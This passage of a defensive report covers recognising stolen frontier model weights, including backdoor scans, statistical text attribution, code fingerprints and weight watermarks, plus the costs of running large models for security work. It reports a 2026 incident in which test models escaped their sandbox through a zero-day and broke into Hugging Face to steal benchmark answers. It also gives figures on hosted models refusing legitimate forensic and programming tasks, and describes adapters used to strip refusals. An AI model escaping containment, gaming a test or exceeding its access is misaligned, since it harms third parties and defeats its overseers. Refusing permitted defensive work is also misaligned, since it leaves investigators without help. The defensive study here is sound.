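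All of them assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only poison the training data has far less control, because ordinary training must be able to learn the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this helps the defender. A backdoored model contains a rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. If the attacker taught the model that rule through labelled examples, a defender can use the same training procedure to learn it from examples. If the rule were too hard to learn, the attacker could not have installed it. In Kaneko's experiments on language models, no backdoor worked for the attacker while having a rule the defender could not learn.

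The defender in this argument needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. After a leak, a defender normally has no such examples. Kaneko's result therefore helps most when somebody has already observed an attack and wants to block all its variations, since blocking one trigger at a time fails against an attacker who can generate more triggers. Memorised examples, like those that Microsoft's scanner extracts, might supply some of the labelled examples. Khilar regards the recovery of triggers from small models as practical support for Kaneko's claim.

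These results are compatible because they are about different attackers. A defender has some reason for hope if the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, or from a redistributor who fine-tuned the model in the usual way. Kaneko's argument doesn't cover an insider who can set the weights directly, or a redistributor with the skill to edit them.

### What a result would justify

Suppose a scan of a leaked frontier model returns a candidate trigger. The researcher can run many ordinary prompts with the candidate added, with similar but meaningless phrases added, and with nothing added, then compare the answers. If a behaviour reliably appears only with the candidate, the copy has a hidden conditional behaviour. That conclusion doesn't depend on how well the scanner performs on large models, because the researcher has seen the behaviour directly. The finding justifies keeping the copy away from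 real work and privately warning the developer.

Even a working trigger doesn't show who put it there, or whether anyone did. TrojAI's researchers found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning that cows always stand on grass. A developer may also have trained in a secret response so it could recognise its own model. Outside defenders can check whether the official model is affected by trying the trigger on the service, though a filter might block it. The developer can test the original model directly.

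A high score without a working trigger is a reason to investigate further, but a poor basis for announcing that a leaked model contains a backdoor. Nobody knows what scores clean models get at frontier size, and in Khilar's small models an unusual training recipe was enough to cause false alarms.

How much a clean scan should reassure anyone depends on how often the scanner would have caught a real backdoor. If p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d the share of backdoors the scanner detects and f its rate of false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean scan is

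p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a backdoor, a clean scan lowers that chance to 1.3 percent. This assumes no false alarms and the 88 percent detection rate that Microsoft measured for fixed phrases. If the scanner caught only 20 percent of backdoors in a frontier model, the chance would still be 8 percent after a clean scan. No published test shows which detection rate is more realistic for frontier models, and the rate could be near zero for a backdoor planted by a skilled insider.

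Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and they were writing about models of only 7 to 9 billion weights. For a frontier model, a clean scan makes a crude backdoor of a familiar type somewhat less likely, but it doesn't justify giving the copy access to passwords, private data or a live network. Checking the copy against a hash confirmed by the developer would do more than any of these scans to rule out tampering after the leak. The researcher would still have the same doubts about the original model as any customer of the official service.

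## Recognising the stolen model when someone uses it

If a thief keeps a stolen model on private servers, defenders have no file to hash or scan. They may still find a phishing email, a piece of malware or a chatbot for sale on a criminal forum. They then need to know whether this particular model was used to make it and whether the use was harmful. These are separate questions, because paying customers use the official model for harmless work and criminals can write phishing emails without any model.

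Developers looking for misuse of their own services already know which model was involved, and they work largely from accounts and logs. In September 2026 Anthropic said the distillation campaign it attributed to Alibaba had peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It also described a hacking group, apparently Russian, that had used AI to build a system for rewriting its malware whenever security tools detected it. Anthropic could see these patterns because it had records of who asked for what over several months. Those records don't exist for a stolen copy, except perhaps on the thief's own machines. Defenders see the finished email or program, usually without the request that led to it.

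### The likelihood test

Anyone with the weights can run a finished text through the model and read off the probability it gave each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would have written the whole text. A high value is weak evidence by itself, because any competent model gives predictable text a high probability. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), this number alone scored between 62 and 99 out of 100 at picking out machine-written news text from 12 models, depending on the model, with an average of 79. A method that also accounted for the model's uncertainty averaged 97.

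A defender can correct for predictability by asking how much more probable the text is under the stolen model, M, than under some alternative, Q. For a text of N tokens, the test computes

L = sum over the tokens of [log p(M) − log p(Q)]

where p(M) and p(Q) are the probabilities the two models gave to each token, given everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and e^L says how many times more probable the text is under M than under Q. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) recalls a standard result from statistics, that no detector can do better than one based on this ratio if both sets of probabilities are known.

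If M really wrote the text, the average of log p(M) − log p(Q) at a given position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions there. It is zero when they predict exactly the same and positive otherwise. The expected total is therefore

expected L = N × D

where D is the average divergence per token.

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 0.05 nats per token. A text of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, then gives 20 nats on average, which corresponds to a ratio of e²⁰, or nearly 5 × 10⁸. A text of 40 tokens, perhaps two sentences, gives 2 nats on average and a ratio of about 7.

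How useful these ratios are depends on how likely M was to be the source before the test. Suppose one in a million texts of the kind under investigation comes from M and the rest come from Q. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio. For the long text, the odds become about 485 to 1 in favour of M, a probability of 99.8 percent. For the short text, the probability rises from one in a million to about seven in a million, which is still too low to be useful.

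The 20 nats are only an average. If L is roughly normally distributed, its variance is about twice its mean, so its standard deviation here would be about 6 nats. Raising odds of one in a million to even takes 13.8 nats, and about one in six 400-token texts that M wrote would fall short of that.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove that the test's false alarms and misses both become exponentially rarer as texts get longer. They also show that for some pairs of models no test can improve on this. In the simplest case, where tokens are independent, the two error rates of any test must add up to at least ½e^(−ND). With the illustrative figures, this minimum is 7 percent for the 40-token text.

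The researchers tried the method on 300-token texts by four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each model, the test had to decide whether that model or one of the other three had written the text. It wrongly named the model in at most 2 percent of cases. It missed at most 4 percent of the model's own texts, except with Llama 3, where it missed 14 percent of the news articles and 10 percent of the Wikipedia-style passages. The alternatives to Llama 3 included Llama 2, a close relative.

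These results are good for checking a handful of suspicious texts but would be useless for searching the internet. If the model wrote one text in a million, a false alarm rate of 2 percent would produce about 20,000 false alarms for each text it wrote. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the model's texts.

Defenders often can't name a sensible Q, so Radvand and colleagues offer another version of the test that compares how unlikely the text is under M with how unlikely M's own writing would be on average. They tried it on three models and three kinds of writing, allowing it to flag at most 1 percent of human texts. It caught at least 90 percent of the machine-written texts in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Wikipedia-style text by the largest model, where it caught 72 percent. Factual writing leaves less choice of words, so people and models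 write it more alike.

### What weakens the test

The formula assumes that the text came from M exactly as the defender runs it. In practice the text comes from some source G, which might be M with an unknown prompt, M after fine-tuning, or M followed by a human editor. The expected total is then

expected L = N × [D(G, Q) − D(G, M)]

where D(G, Q) is the average divergence of G from Q, and D(G, M) its divergence from M. If G is 0.06 nats from Q and 0.04 from M, the 400-token text gives only 8 nats. That is a ratio of about 3,000, and it raises a probability of one in a million to just 0.3 percent. If G is closer to Q than to M, the test points to the wrong model, and a longer text makes the mistake look more certain.

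The most common difficulty may be that the investigator doesn't know the prompt. A model told to write like a hurried bank clerk produces words that would be improbable without that instruction. In the trials by Radvand and colleagues, the prompt was the first 30 tokens of the text, so the test could use it. An investigator who has only an email must guess the prompt. She can score the email under many plausible prompts and average the probabilities, which helps if one of the guesses is close to the real prompt.

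Editing has a similar effect. Radvand and colleagues also tested their method on about six million texts, many of them deliberately altered. They used a small stand-in model because they had no access to the models that had written the texts. Swapping words for synonyms and adding spaces weakened detection the most. A defender can strip out extra spaces but can't easily restore the original words.

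A thief who fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing requests also makes its weights differ from the defender's copy. If the altered version circulates too, the defender can score texts with that version instead.

A stolen model has the same weights as the official one, so the divergence between them is zero and no amount of text can distinguish them. Customers of a popular service also produce far more text than a thief is likely to, so text that perfectly matches M will usually come from one of them.

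Only the developer can take this further, by searching its records for the text. If its model almost certainly wrote a long passage and the search finds no customer who received it, somebody may be running a copy. But the search could also fail for other reasons, for example because the developer deleted the records or because the customer used the model through a cloud provider that kept the records itself. Text that the official service reliably refuses to write is less likely to have come from a customer, although some customers get around refusals.

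### Fingerprints in code

A fingerprint is a trait that nobody deliberately gave a model, such as a preference for certain words or ways of structuring code. Defenders can train a classifier to recognise these traits from labelled examples. They can buy the examples from the official service, so they don't need the weights. A leaked copy would mainly add examples of what that service refuses to produce, including malware.

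In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models the same 250 programming tasks, ten times each, and trained classifiers to tell which model had written a program. The best classifier was right 95.8 percent of the time when choosing among five of OpenAI's GPT models, and 88.5 percent when choosing among all 20. An earlier paper, *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), did similar work on C programs and distinguished models from five different families.

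The fingerprints survived some attempts to disguise the code. In a faster version of the 20-model experiment, the classifier was 86 percent accurate on the original programs, 84 percent after a tool replaced the names of variables and functions with short meaningless ones, and 80 percent on programs that another tool scrambled and a third partly restored. Tihanyi and colleagues think the classifier relies mostly on how a program is organised and how data moves through it, which renaming doesn't change.

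Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, try to isolate the model's style directly. Their system turns each program into a list of numbers and estimates the part that reflects the task, which programs for the same task should share. It subtracts that part and uses what remains to identify the model. They tested it on 91,804 programs by Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, in four languages, and report reliable attribution.

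All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of models, so they attribute even a program written by a human or an unlisted model to one on the list. This is a serious weakness if the developer never released the stolen model, because defenders would have no examples from which to add it. Tihanyi and colleagues also warn that fingerprints may change as models change, and that someone could imitate another model's style.

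Malware signatures based on a file hash avoid this problem because a match identifies the file exactly. A model's output has no equivalent fixed identifier. When Tihanyi and colleagues compared the wording of programs that GPT-5 had written, the median overlap was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier can find what such programs have in common, but it produces a probability and needs a realistic prior, as the likelihood test does.

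Real malware is also harder to examine than the programs in these experiments. Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security looks for tidy comments on every function, uniform log messages in good English and the occasional emoji, according to Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026). Malware often reaches analysts in compiled form, which no longer contains the comments. Analysts can partly reconstruct the source, but they lose much of the context, and many malware authors use tools that scramble the code further. Kaye's signs also point to AI in general and don't show which model a criminal used.

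### What investigators identified in 2026

In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had probably used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit got past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw before the group could use it widely. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) lists the signs of AI use in the code, which included tutorial-style explanatory notes, a textbook layout and an invented severity score for the flaw. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) notes that Google did not identify the model, though it did not believe its own Gemini was involved.

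Investigators got further with VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux cloud servers that grew to more than 88,000 lines of code. According to The Hacker News' *VoidLink Linux Malware Framework Built with AI Assistance* (2026), the security company Sysdig suspected that AI had helped write it because its debugging messages all had exactly the same format, its sample data included the name "John Doe", and every component was labelled version 3.

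Check Point Research learned which tool VoidLink's author had used from helper files, not from the code's style. An AI programming assistant, TRAE SOLO, had created the files automatically. The author had apparently copied them to a server along with the source code and left the directory open to the public. Check Point then repeated the author's steps with the same assistant and got code that resembled VoidLink's.

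Other malware calls a commercial model while it runs, so it has to contain what it needs to reach that model. Cisco's Talos researchers built a tool called CAIRN that searches file records for embedded prompts and the network addresses of AI services. They used it to find CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that asks four models to vote on whether to steal data, inject code or make itself permanent on the machine. It breaks ties in favour of DeepSeek, then Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). The copy that Talos examined had only placeholder keys, so the researchers never saw it complete an attack.

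A frontier model is far too large to run on a victim's computer, so malware that used a stolen one would need the address of a server running it instead of the address of a commercial service. CLOSEDQUORUM can operate without its own control server because it relies on commercial services. Criminals with a stolen model would have to run their own server, and defenders are used to finding and blocking such servers.

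In these cases investigators named a tool or model only when the attacker had left its name behind. They don't seem to have identified the model behind an attack from its style or by a likelihood test in any public case from 2026. Attackers may also plant false clues. Joe Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, expects AI to make it easier to imitate another group's style, language and infrastructure, according to IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*.

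### Whether the use was harmful

Even proof that a stolen model wrote a particular text wouldn't show that the text did any harm. A fake bank notice can match a real one word for word except for the link. Code that breaks into a server may come from a criminal or from a tester hired by the server's owner. A misuse signature, a pattern that indicates harmful use of a particular model, therefore has to include something about the circumstances, such as where the link leads or whether the owner gave permission.

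Defenders can usually judge those circumstances without knowing the model. A mail filter can block the false link, and security software can stop a program from copying passwords, whoever or whatever wrote them, so identifying the model adds little to this everyday work. Alon Noy of the security company Astelia told IT Brew that AI-assisted attacks might shift attention from attribution towards detection and prevention, although companies and governments still need attribution when they decide how to respond. Recognising a stolen model matters most for those decisions and for a developer trying to find out whether its weights have been leaked or stolen.

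Attackers can evade signatures based on patterns in a model's output, as they can FireEye's rules, by rewriting whatever the signatures match. Someone with a stolen model could automate the rewriting of its prose or code, as the group Anthropic described did with its malware, and would need only computing time to do so.

### Testing a suspect service

Investigators can identify a stolen model much more easily when they can send prompts to it, for example because criminals sell access to it. They then know the prompt and can collect as much text as the service allows. At 0.05 nats of evidence per token, 10,000 tokens of answers would provide 500 nats, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior.

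An investigator with a leaked copy can also send the same prompts to that copy and to the suspect service, then compare the answers. If both always pick the most probable token, two copies of the same model should agree for long stretches, though small numerical differences between machines can make them diverge. Close agreement is good evidence that the service runs the same weights, but a modified version is harder to identify from a looser resemblance. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives if they learned from similar data.

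Their own test looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Developers normally shuffle the data, and a model remembers examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. If the suspect derives from the developer's model, it should find the later examples slightly more probable. An independent model has no reason to follow that order, even if it learned from the same texts. The test computes

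ρ = rank correlation between i and [log p(suspect, x(i)) − log p(reference, x(i))]

where x(i) is the training example in position i, and the reference is some unrelated model. Subtracting the reference corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others, and it cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become convincing because there are so many examples. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n with n examples, so with a million examples even 0.01 is ten times the chance level.

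Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open-weight Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of an independent model showing so strong a correlation was at most about one in 100 million. Three of the Pythia versions with the weakest results escaped the test, but fine-tuning had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. One OLMo model still showed traces of its early training after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although detecting them took 256 million tokens of queries. The method also works on services that return only text, but it requires more estimation.

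The test even seems to have revealed a mistake in a model's documentation. One of the Pythia models was listed as trained on data with duplicates removed, but its correlations matched the order of the version that still had them.

A stolen copy doesn't come with the training order, so only the developer can run this test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the developer's claims.

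They also developed tests for investigators who have some text but no service to query. One counts phrases that the text shares with each stage of the training data, and it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than these variants do. With 640 tokens from an OLMo model of 7 billion weights, chance would produce the median result about once in 700 tries. That might support an existing suspicion, but about 1,400 of every million unrelated texts would give a result this strong. In experiments with much smaller models, the test was also less powerful when the suspect model had been substantially fine-tuned. Repeating even 1 percent of a frontier model's training would be expensive.

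### Marks placed in the weights

A developer can mark its model in case it is stolen. For example, it might train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then ask a suspect service that question. This mark is technically a backdoor, and as with other backdoors, a thief who discovers it can try to train it out.

Watermarks in the text a model produces are less useful for recognising a stolen model. Some providers adjust how their service picks tokens so that its output contains a hidden statistical pattern. The adjustment is usually part of the software that runs the model, so if somebody runs the stolen weights with other software, the output won't contain the pattern.

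A forensic watermark is a mark in the weights. If the developer gives each copy a different mark, a recovered file can show which copy was leaked or stolen.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested such a mark on one layer of a small language model. It carries a message of 128 bits recording where and when that copy was in use, with extra bits added so that the message can survive some damage. They spread the bits over randomly chosen weights and changed each of these by the small amount

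γ = 6σ / √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen. A change this small is invisible in any single weight. The developer knows which weights to look at and in which direction each one moved. Adding them up with the right signs gives a total of R × γ, or 6σ√R, while unmarked weights would typically give a random total of about σ√R. The mark therefore stands out roughly six times above the noise, but only for someone who knows the pattern.

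To help the mark survive, the researchers calculated the direction in which further training would push the weights and placed the mark at right angles to it. The calculation took a tenth of a second. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens at various learning rates. Fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message each time.

These results are encouraging for a measure that needs almost no resources. But Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose, and a capable thief would have good reason to try. A thief who obtained two copies with different marks could compare them and see which weights differ. The results also come from fairly light fine-tuning of a single layer, so they don't show how well the mark would survive in a frontier model that several people had altered and compressed.

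A defender needs the weights file to read the mark, so the mark can't help someone who has only an email or access to a suspect service. Once somebody recovers a copy, though, the developer could use the mark to identify which server to investigate.

### What a developer could publish after a theft

FireEye published rules for detecting its stolen tools without publishing the tools themselves. An AI developer could try something similar, and could publish several things to help others recognise its stolen model, each with different drawbacks.

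| What the developer provides | What defenders could do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of the stolen file | Recognise an unaltered copy | Any conversion of the file changes the hash |
| A classifier for the model's style | Screen text and code for likely matches | Criminals can test their edits against it |
| A private scoring service | Run the likelihood test on suspicious text | Defenders must send their evidence to the developer |
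| Part of the training order | Test a suspect service for derived models | It reveals some of the training data |
| The key to a forensic watermark | Check the origin of a recovered file | The thief learns which weights to alter |

The scoring service looks the most promising. A defender would submit a text and receive the probability the model assigns to each token, while the weights stayed with the developer. A thief would learn little from the service, since anyone with the weights can already calculate these probabilities. But it might help others, such as customers who want to disguise their use of the official model, so the developer would probably limit access to defenders it trusts.

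Outsiders sometimes don't need the developer's help. Several commercial services already show token probabilities, though Radvand and colleagues note that Claude's does not. Where a service shows only text, they estimate the probabilities by asking the model to continue from the same point many times. With 1,000 samples at each position, the results in most of their trials were nearly as good as with exact probabilities. This takes 300,000 short requests for a 300-token text, and it works only if the service lets customers continue a text from any point.

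With these options, defenders don't necessarily need a leaked copy to recognise a stolen model, but they do depend on the developer. To publish a fingerprint of the stolen file, the developer would have to admit the theft, and it may not know that one has happened. A scoring service could run all the time, however, and a strong match that the developer couldn't trace to any customer might be the first sign that its weights had been stolen.

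## Running a frontier-size model for defence: uses and costs

A defender can also use a capable model for tasks such as searching software for flaws or reconstructing what an intruder did. She has to be able to run the model but doesn't have to understand its internals, and she may not need a leaked one. The best evidence on whether she does comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open-weight models.

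### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack began with a malicious dataset uploaded to Hugging Face, which processes uploaded datasets automatically. The dataset's settings made the processing software read files it should not have read and later run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials and used them to move from one group of servers to another over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not yet know which model the agent used or who had started it.

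OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agent was its own. The company had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had reduced their refusals and left off its usual filters. The models found a zero-day in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and used it to get out of the isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

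Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in, though it could have done so sooner. Several security tools raised alerts during the four-and-a-half-day attack, but the company's systems did not give them a high enough priority or connect them to each other, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the technical report that the company released on 27 July.

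The investigators then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the later report, the agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The investigators had to find the actions that had worked, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

They first tried hosted models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Analysing an attack this way requires submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of these requests. According to noze, the safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one.

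The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version of it on Hugging Face's own machines. The model helped them decode the agent's traffic. The agent had cut its data into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agent had collected, and the investigators recovered the rest after reproducing the key. They also used the model to build a tool for browsing the agent's actions.

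Hugging Face estimates that this took hours, where such work would usually take days. Nobody repeated the investigation without the model, but a large time saving is plausible given how many events there were to read. The investigation found that the only customer content the agent had read was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

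### What Hugging Face gained from its own model

Because the investigators ran GLM-5.2 locally, no provider could refuse their requests or suspend their account, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left Hugging Face's systems. A hosted model with looser safeguards might have accepted the data, but Hugging Face would still have had to send working credentials to another company. The same applies to the programmes through which developers give approved defenders less restricted models. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack.

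People drew different conclusions from the refusals. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that American developers should stop limiting tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The attack supports that caution, since it came from models whose developer had turned off most of their safeguards.

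Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes a large open-weight model released in July 2026, includes some figures on how often safeguards interrupt technical work. Moonshot ran several models on 80 programming tasks, some of which involved security. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and handed 13 to a fallback, GPT-5.6 Sol's security filter stopped 10, and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot designed the test itself and sells a competing model. An investigator working through an attacker's log would probably meet more refusals, because almost everything in it looks like an attack.

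Hugging Face didn't need stolen weights for any of this. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, as Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. A leaked model would have been useful only if it did the job much better than the models the company could lawfully download, which seems doubtful for reading logs. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on a test of command-line work and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0.

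A leaked model would also have been a poor choice for an investigation like this one. The logs contained many working credentials, so it was important to use a model that had not been tampered with. A leaked copy is harder to check for tampering than GLM-5.2, whose files anyone can compare with the ones Z.ai published. A leaked Claude would still have its refusal training, which the investigators might have had to remove during an emergency.

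### Searching software for flaws

The case for using a leaked model is stronger when only the best models can do the work, which may be true of finding software flaws. An agent reads a program's code, guesses where it might mishandle an input, writes such an input and runs the program on it. If the program crashes or exposes data, the flaw is real. Because the agent can check its guesses, it can make many wrong ones without wasting a human reviewer's time.

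In May 2026 a group of universities published ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models later tried to cheat on. In the test, an agent tries to turn each of 898 known flaws in real programs, such as the Linux kernel, into a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 120, according to the passage that Willison quotes. GPT-5.4 succeeded with 54, and no other combination of model and agent software reached 15. Defenders also write exploits, which is a separate task from finding flaws, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. A defender limited to one of the weaker models in May would have been unable to write most of the exploits that Mythos could. Newer open-weight models have probably narrowed that gap.

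OpenAI's models also found unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory. One was the zero-day that let them out of the test environment, and they found the others during OpenAI's review of the incident. OpenAI reported them all to JFrog. This is a good example of defensive use, although OpenAI was running its own models.

A patch to Artifactory also protects people from a thief who runs the same model, which a fix for a jailbreak does not. But after a public leak, criminals could search the same programs for flaws, and they wouldn't have to write a patch or wait for customers to install it. Software makers have one advantage when they keep a program's source code private, because they can let a model on their own machines read it.

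### How large the models are

Running a model takes much more hardware than running malware. The space its weights occupy is

storage = number of weights × bytes per weight

A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, and one stored at four bits takes half a byte. Developers usually train models at 16 bits or more and often compress the weights for use. Compression makes each weight less precise, but the model loses little quality if it is done well.

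Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each or 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Moonshot released only the four-bit version, which came to 1.56 terabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it. Most of the excess is probably scaling factors, which the format stores with each small block of weights, and parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. One copy of Kimi K3 takes up as much space as more than 400,000 copies of the WannaCry worm, which was a file of about 3.6 megabytes.

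GLM-5.2 is smaller, with 744 billion weights according to the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026). At 16 bits each, they need about 1.5 terabytes. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, counted about 753 billion in the published files, which hardly changes the total. A user's four-bit version takes about 459 gigabytes, according to Lorbus's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*. Anthropic's "multi-terabyte" weights suggest that a leaked frontier model would be closer in size to Kimi K3 than to GLM-5.2.

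Files this large are slow to transfer, but downloading Kimi K3 at a gigabit a second takes only about three and a half hours. The main obstacle is the memory needed to run it. Models like this run on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once, and the weights have to fit in the GPUs' own fast memory. Both models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, so each token involves only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. This saves much calculation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts.

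### Running a model

According to Hyperstack, Kimi K3 needs at least one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. Such a server has about 2.1 terabytes of GPU memory, and the weights leave roughly half a terabyte of it free for the text the model is working on. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users. But a team investigating one attack can accept a slower model.

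Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median advertised price of a B300 at $9.32 an hour in early November 2026. At that price, eight cost about $75 an hour, or $1,800 a day. The four-bit GLM-5.2 also runs on eight older B200s, a configuration NVIDIA tested, for about $64 an hour. Few of these machines may be free at short notice. Sarı could confirm that GPUs were available for only 10 percent of B300 listings and 15 percent of B200 listings, though many of the others didn't show whether they had any.

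A buyer has to spend far more at once. The British retailer Scan lists an eight-GPU B300 server at about £540,000 and gives no delivery date (Scan's *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026) cites an estimate of $300,000 to $350,000 for the same type of machine but calls it unverified. That estimate is hard to believe, since the same guide puts servers with the older B200 at $400,000 to $500,000. A shortage of memory chips has added at least 20 to 30 percent to the price of GPU servers, according to TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*. The buyer also needs a suitable room, because a B200 server can draw 14.3 kilowatts.

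The calculation itself is cheap if the server stays busy. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens a second per GPU and put the cost at 10 to 14 cents per million tokens. It assumed that a GPU costs at most $3 an hour. At Sarı's median price the same speed works out at

$9.32 / (6,083 × 3,600 tokens) ≈ $0.43 per million tokens

Suppose each of the agent's 17,600 actions took 2,000 tokens to describe and the model read the whole log ten times. The model would read 352 million tokens, which eight GPUs at this speed would process in about two hours for about $150. A real investigation would be less efficient because people would stop to read the results and ask new questions. Even so, the size of the log was not a major obstacle for a model of this kind.

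Most of the cost comes from keeping a server ready. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also tells security teams to plan for AI models refusing their requests. Reserving eight B300s for a year at Sarı's median reserved price would cost about $350,000. Most organisations would do better to test a model on rented machines, save the set-up and rent again when they need it, although this would put the attack data on a cloud provider's hardware.

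These prices also apply only if software to run the model already exists. Moonshot and Z.ai made their models compatible with standard programs for running large models, and Z.ai lists two programs that can fine-tune GLM-5.2. A leaked file comes with no such support. If the model's architecture were unusual, engineers might need weeks to make it run at a reasonable speed, unless the developer's own software had leaked with it.

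### Fine-tuning a model

Fine-tuning every weight takes several times more memory than running the model. With the usual method, called Adam, training keeps the following for each weight:

- the weight itself at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which says how to change it (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes)
- two running averages of past gradients (8 bytes)

Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft calculated in *ZeRO* (2020) that mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, GLM-5.2 would need about 12 terabytes, eight times the size of its 16-bit weights, and Kimi K3 would need about 45. These figures exclude the activations stored during training.

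| Task | Memory for the weights and training data kept with them | Smallest number of GPUs | Rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | 0.46 TB | 8 B200 (as tested) | $64 |
| Run Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 8 B300 | $75 |
| Fine-tune all of GLM-5.2 | 11.9 TB | 48 B300 | $447 |
| Fine-tune all of Kimi K3 | 44.8 TB | 176 B300 | $1,640 |

The fine-tuning rows assume whole servers with 2.1 terabytes of memory each and leave almost none of it for activations, so real projects would need more. Some training methods use less memory because they keep fewer or smaller numbers per weight.

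Most people who fine-tune a large model freeze its original weights and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. An adapter with a thousandth as many weights as GLM-5.2 would need only about 12 gigabytes of memory on top of the frozen model, so the whole job might fit on one server. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used adapters to remove most refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, with one GPU and for less than $200.

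Defenders can use adapters to test a stolen model's full abilities, but thieves can also use them to remove its refusals without 12 terabytes of memory. The memory requirement of full fine-tuning therefore protects the public less than readers might infer from the table. It mainly limits people who want to teach the model a substantial new skill.

### Interpretability at frontier size

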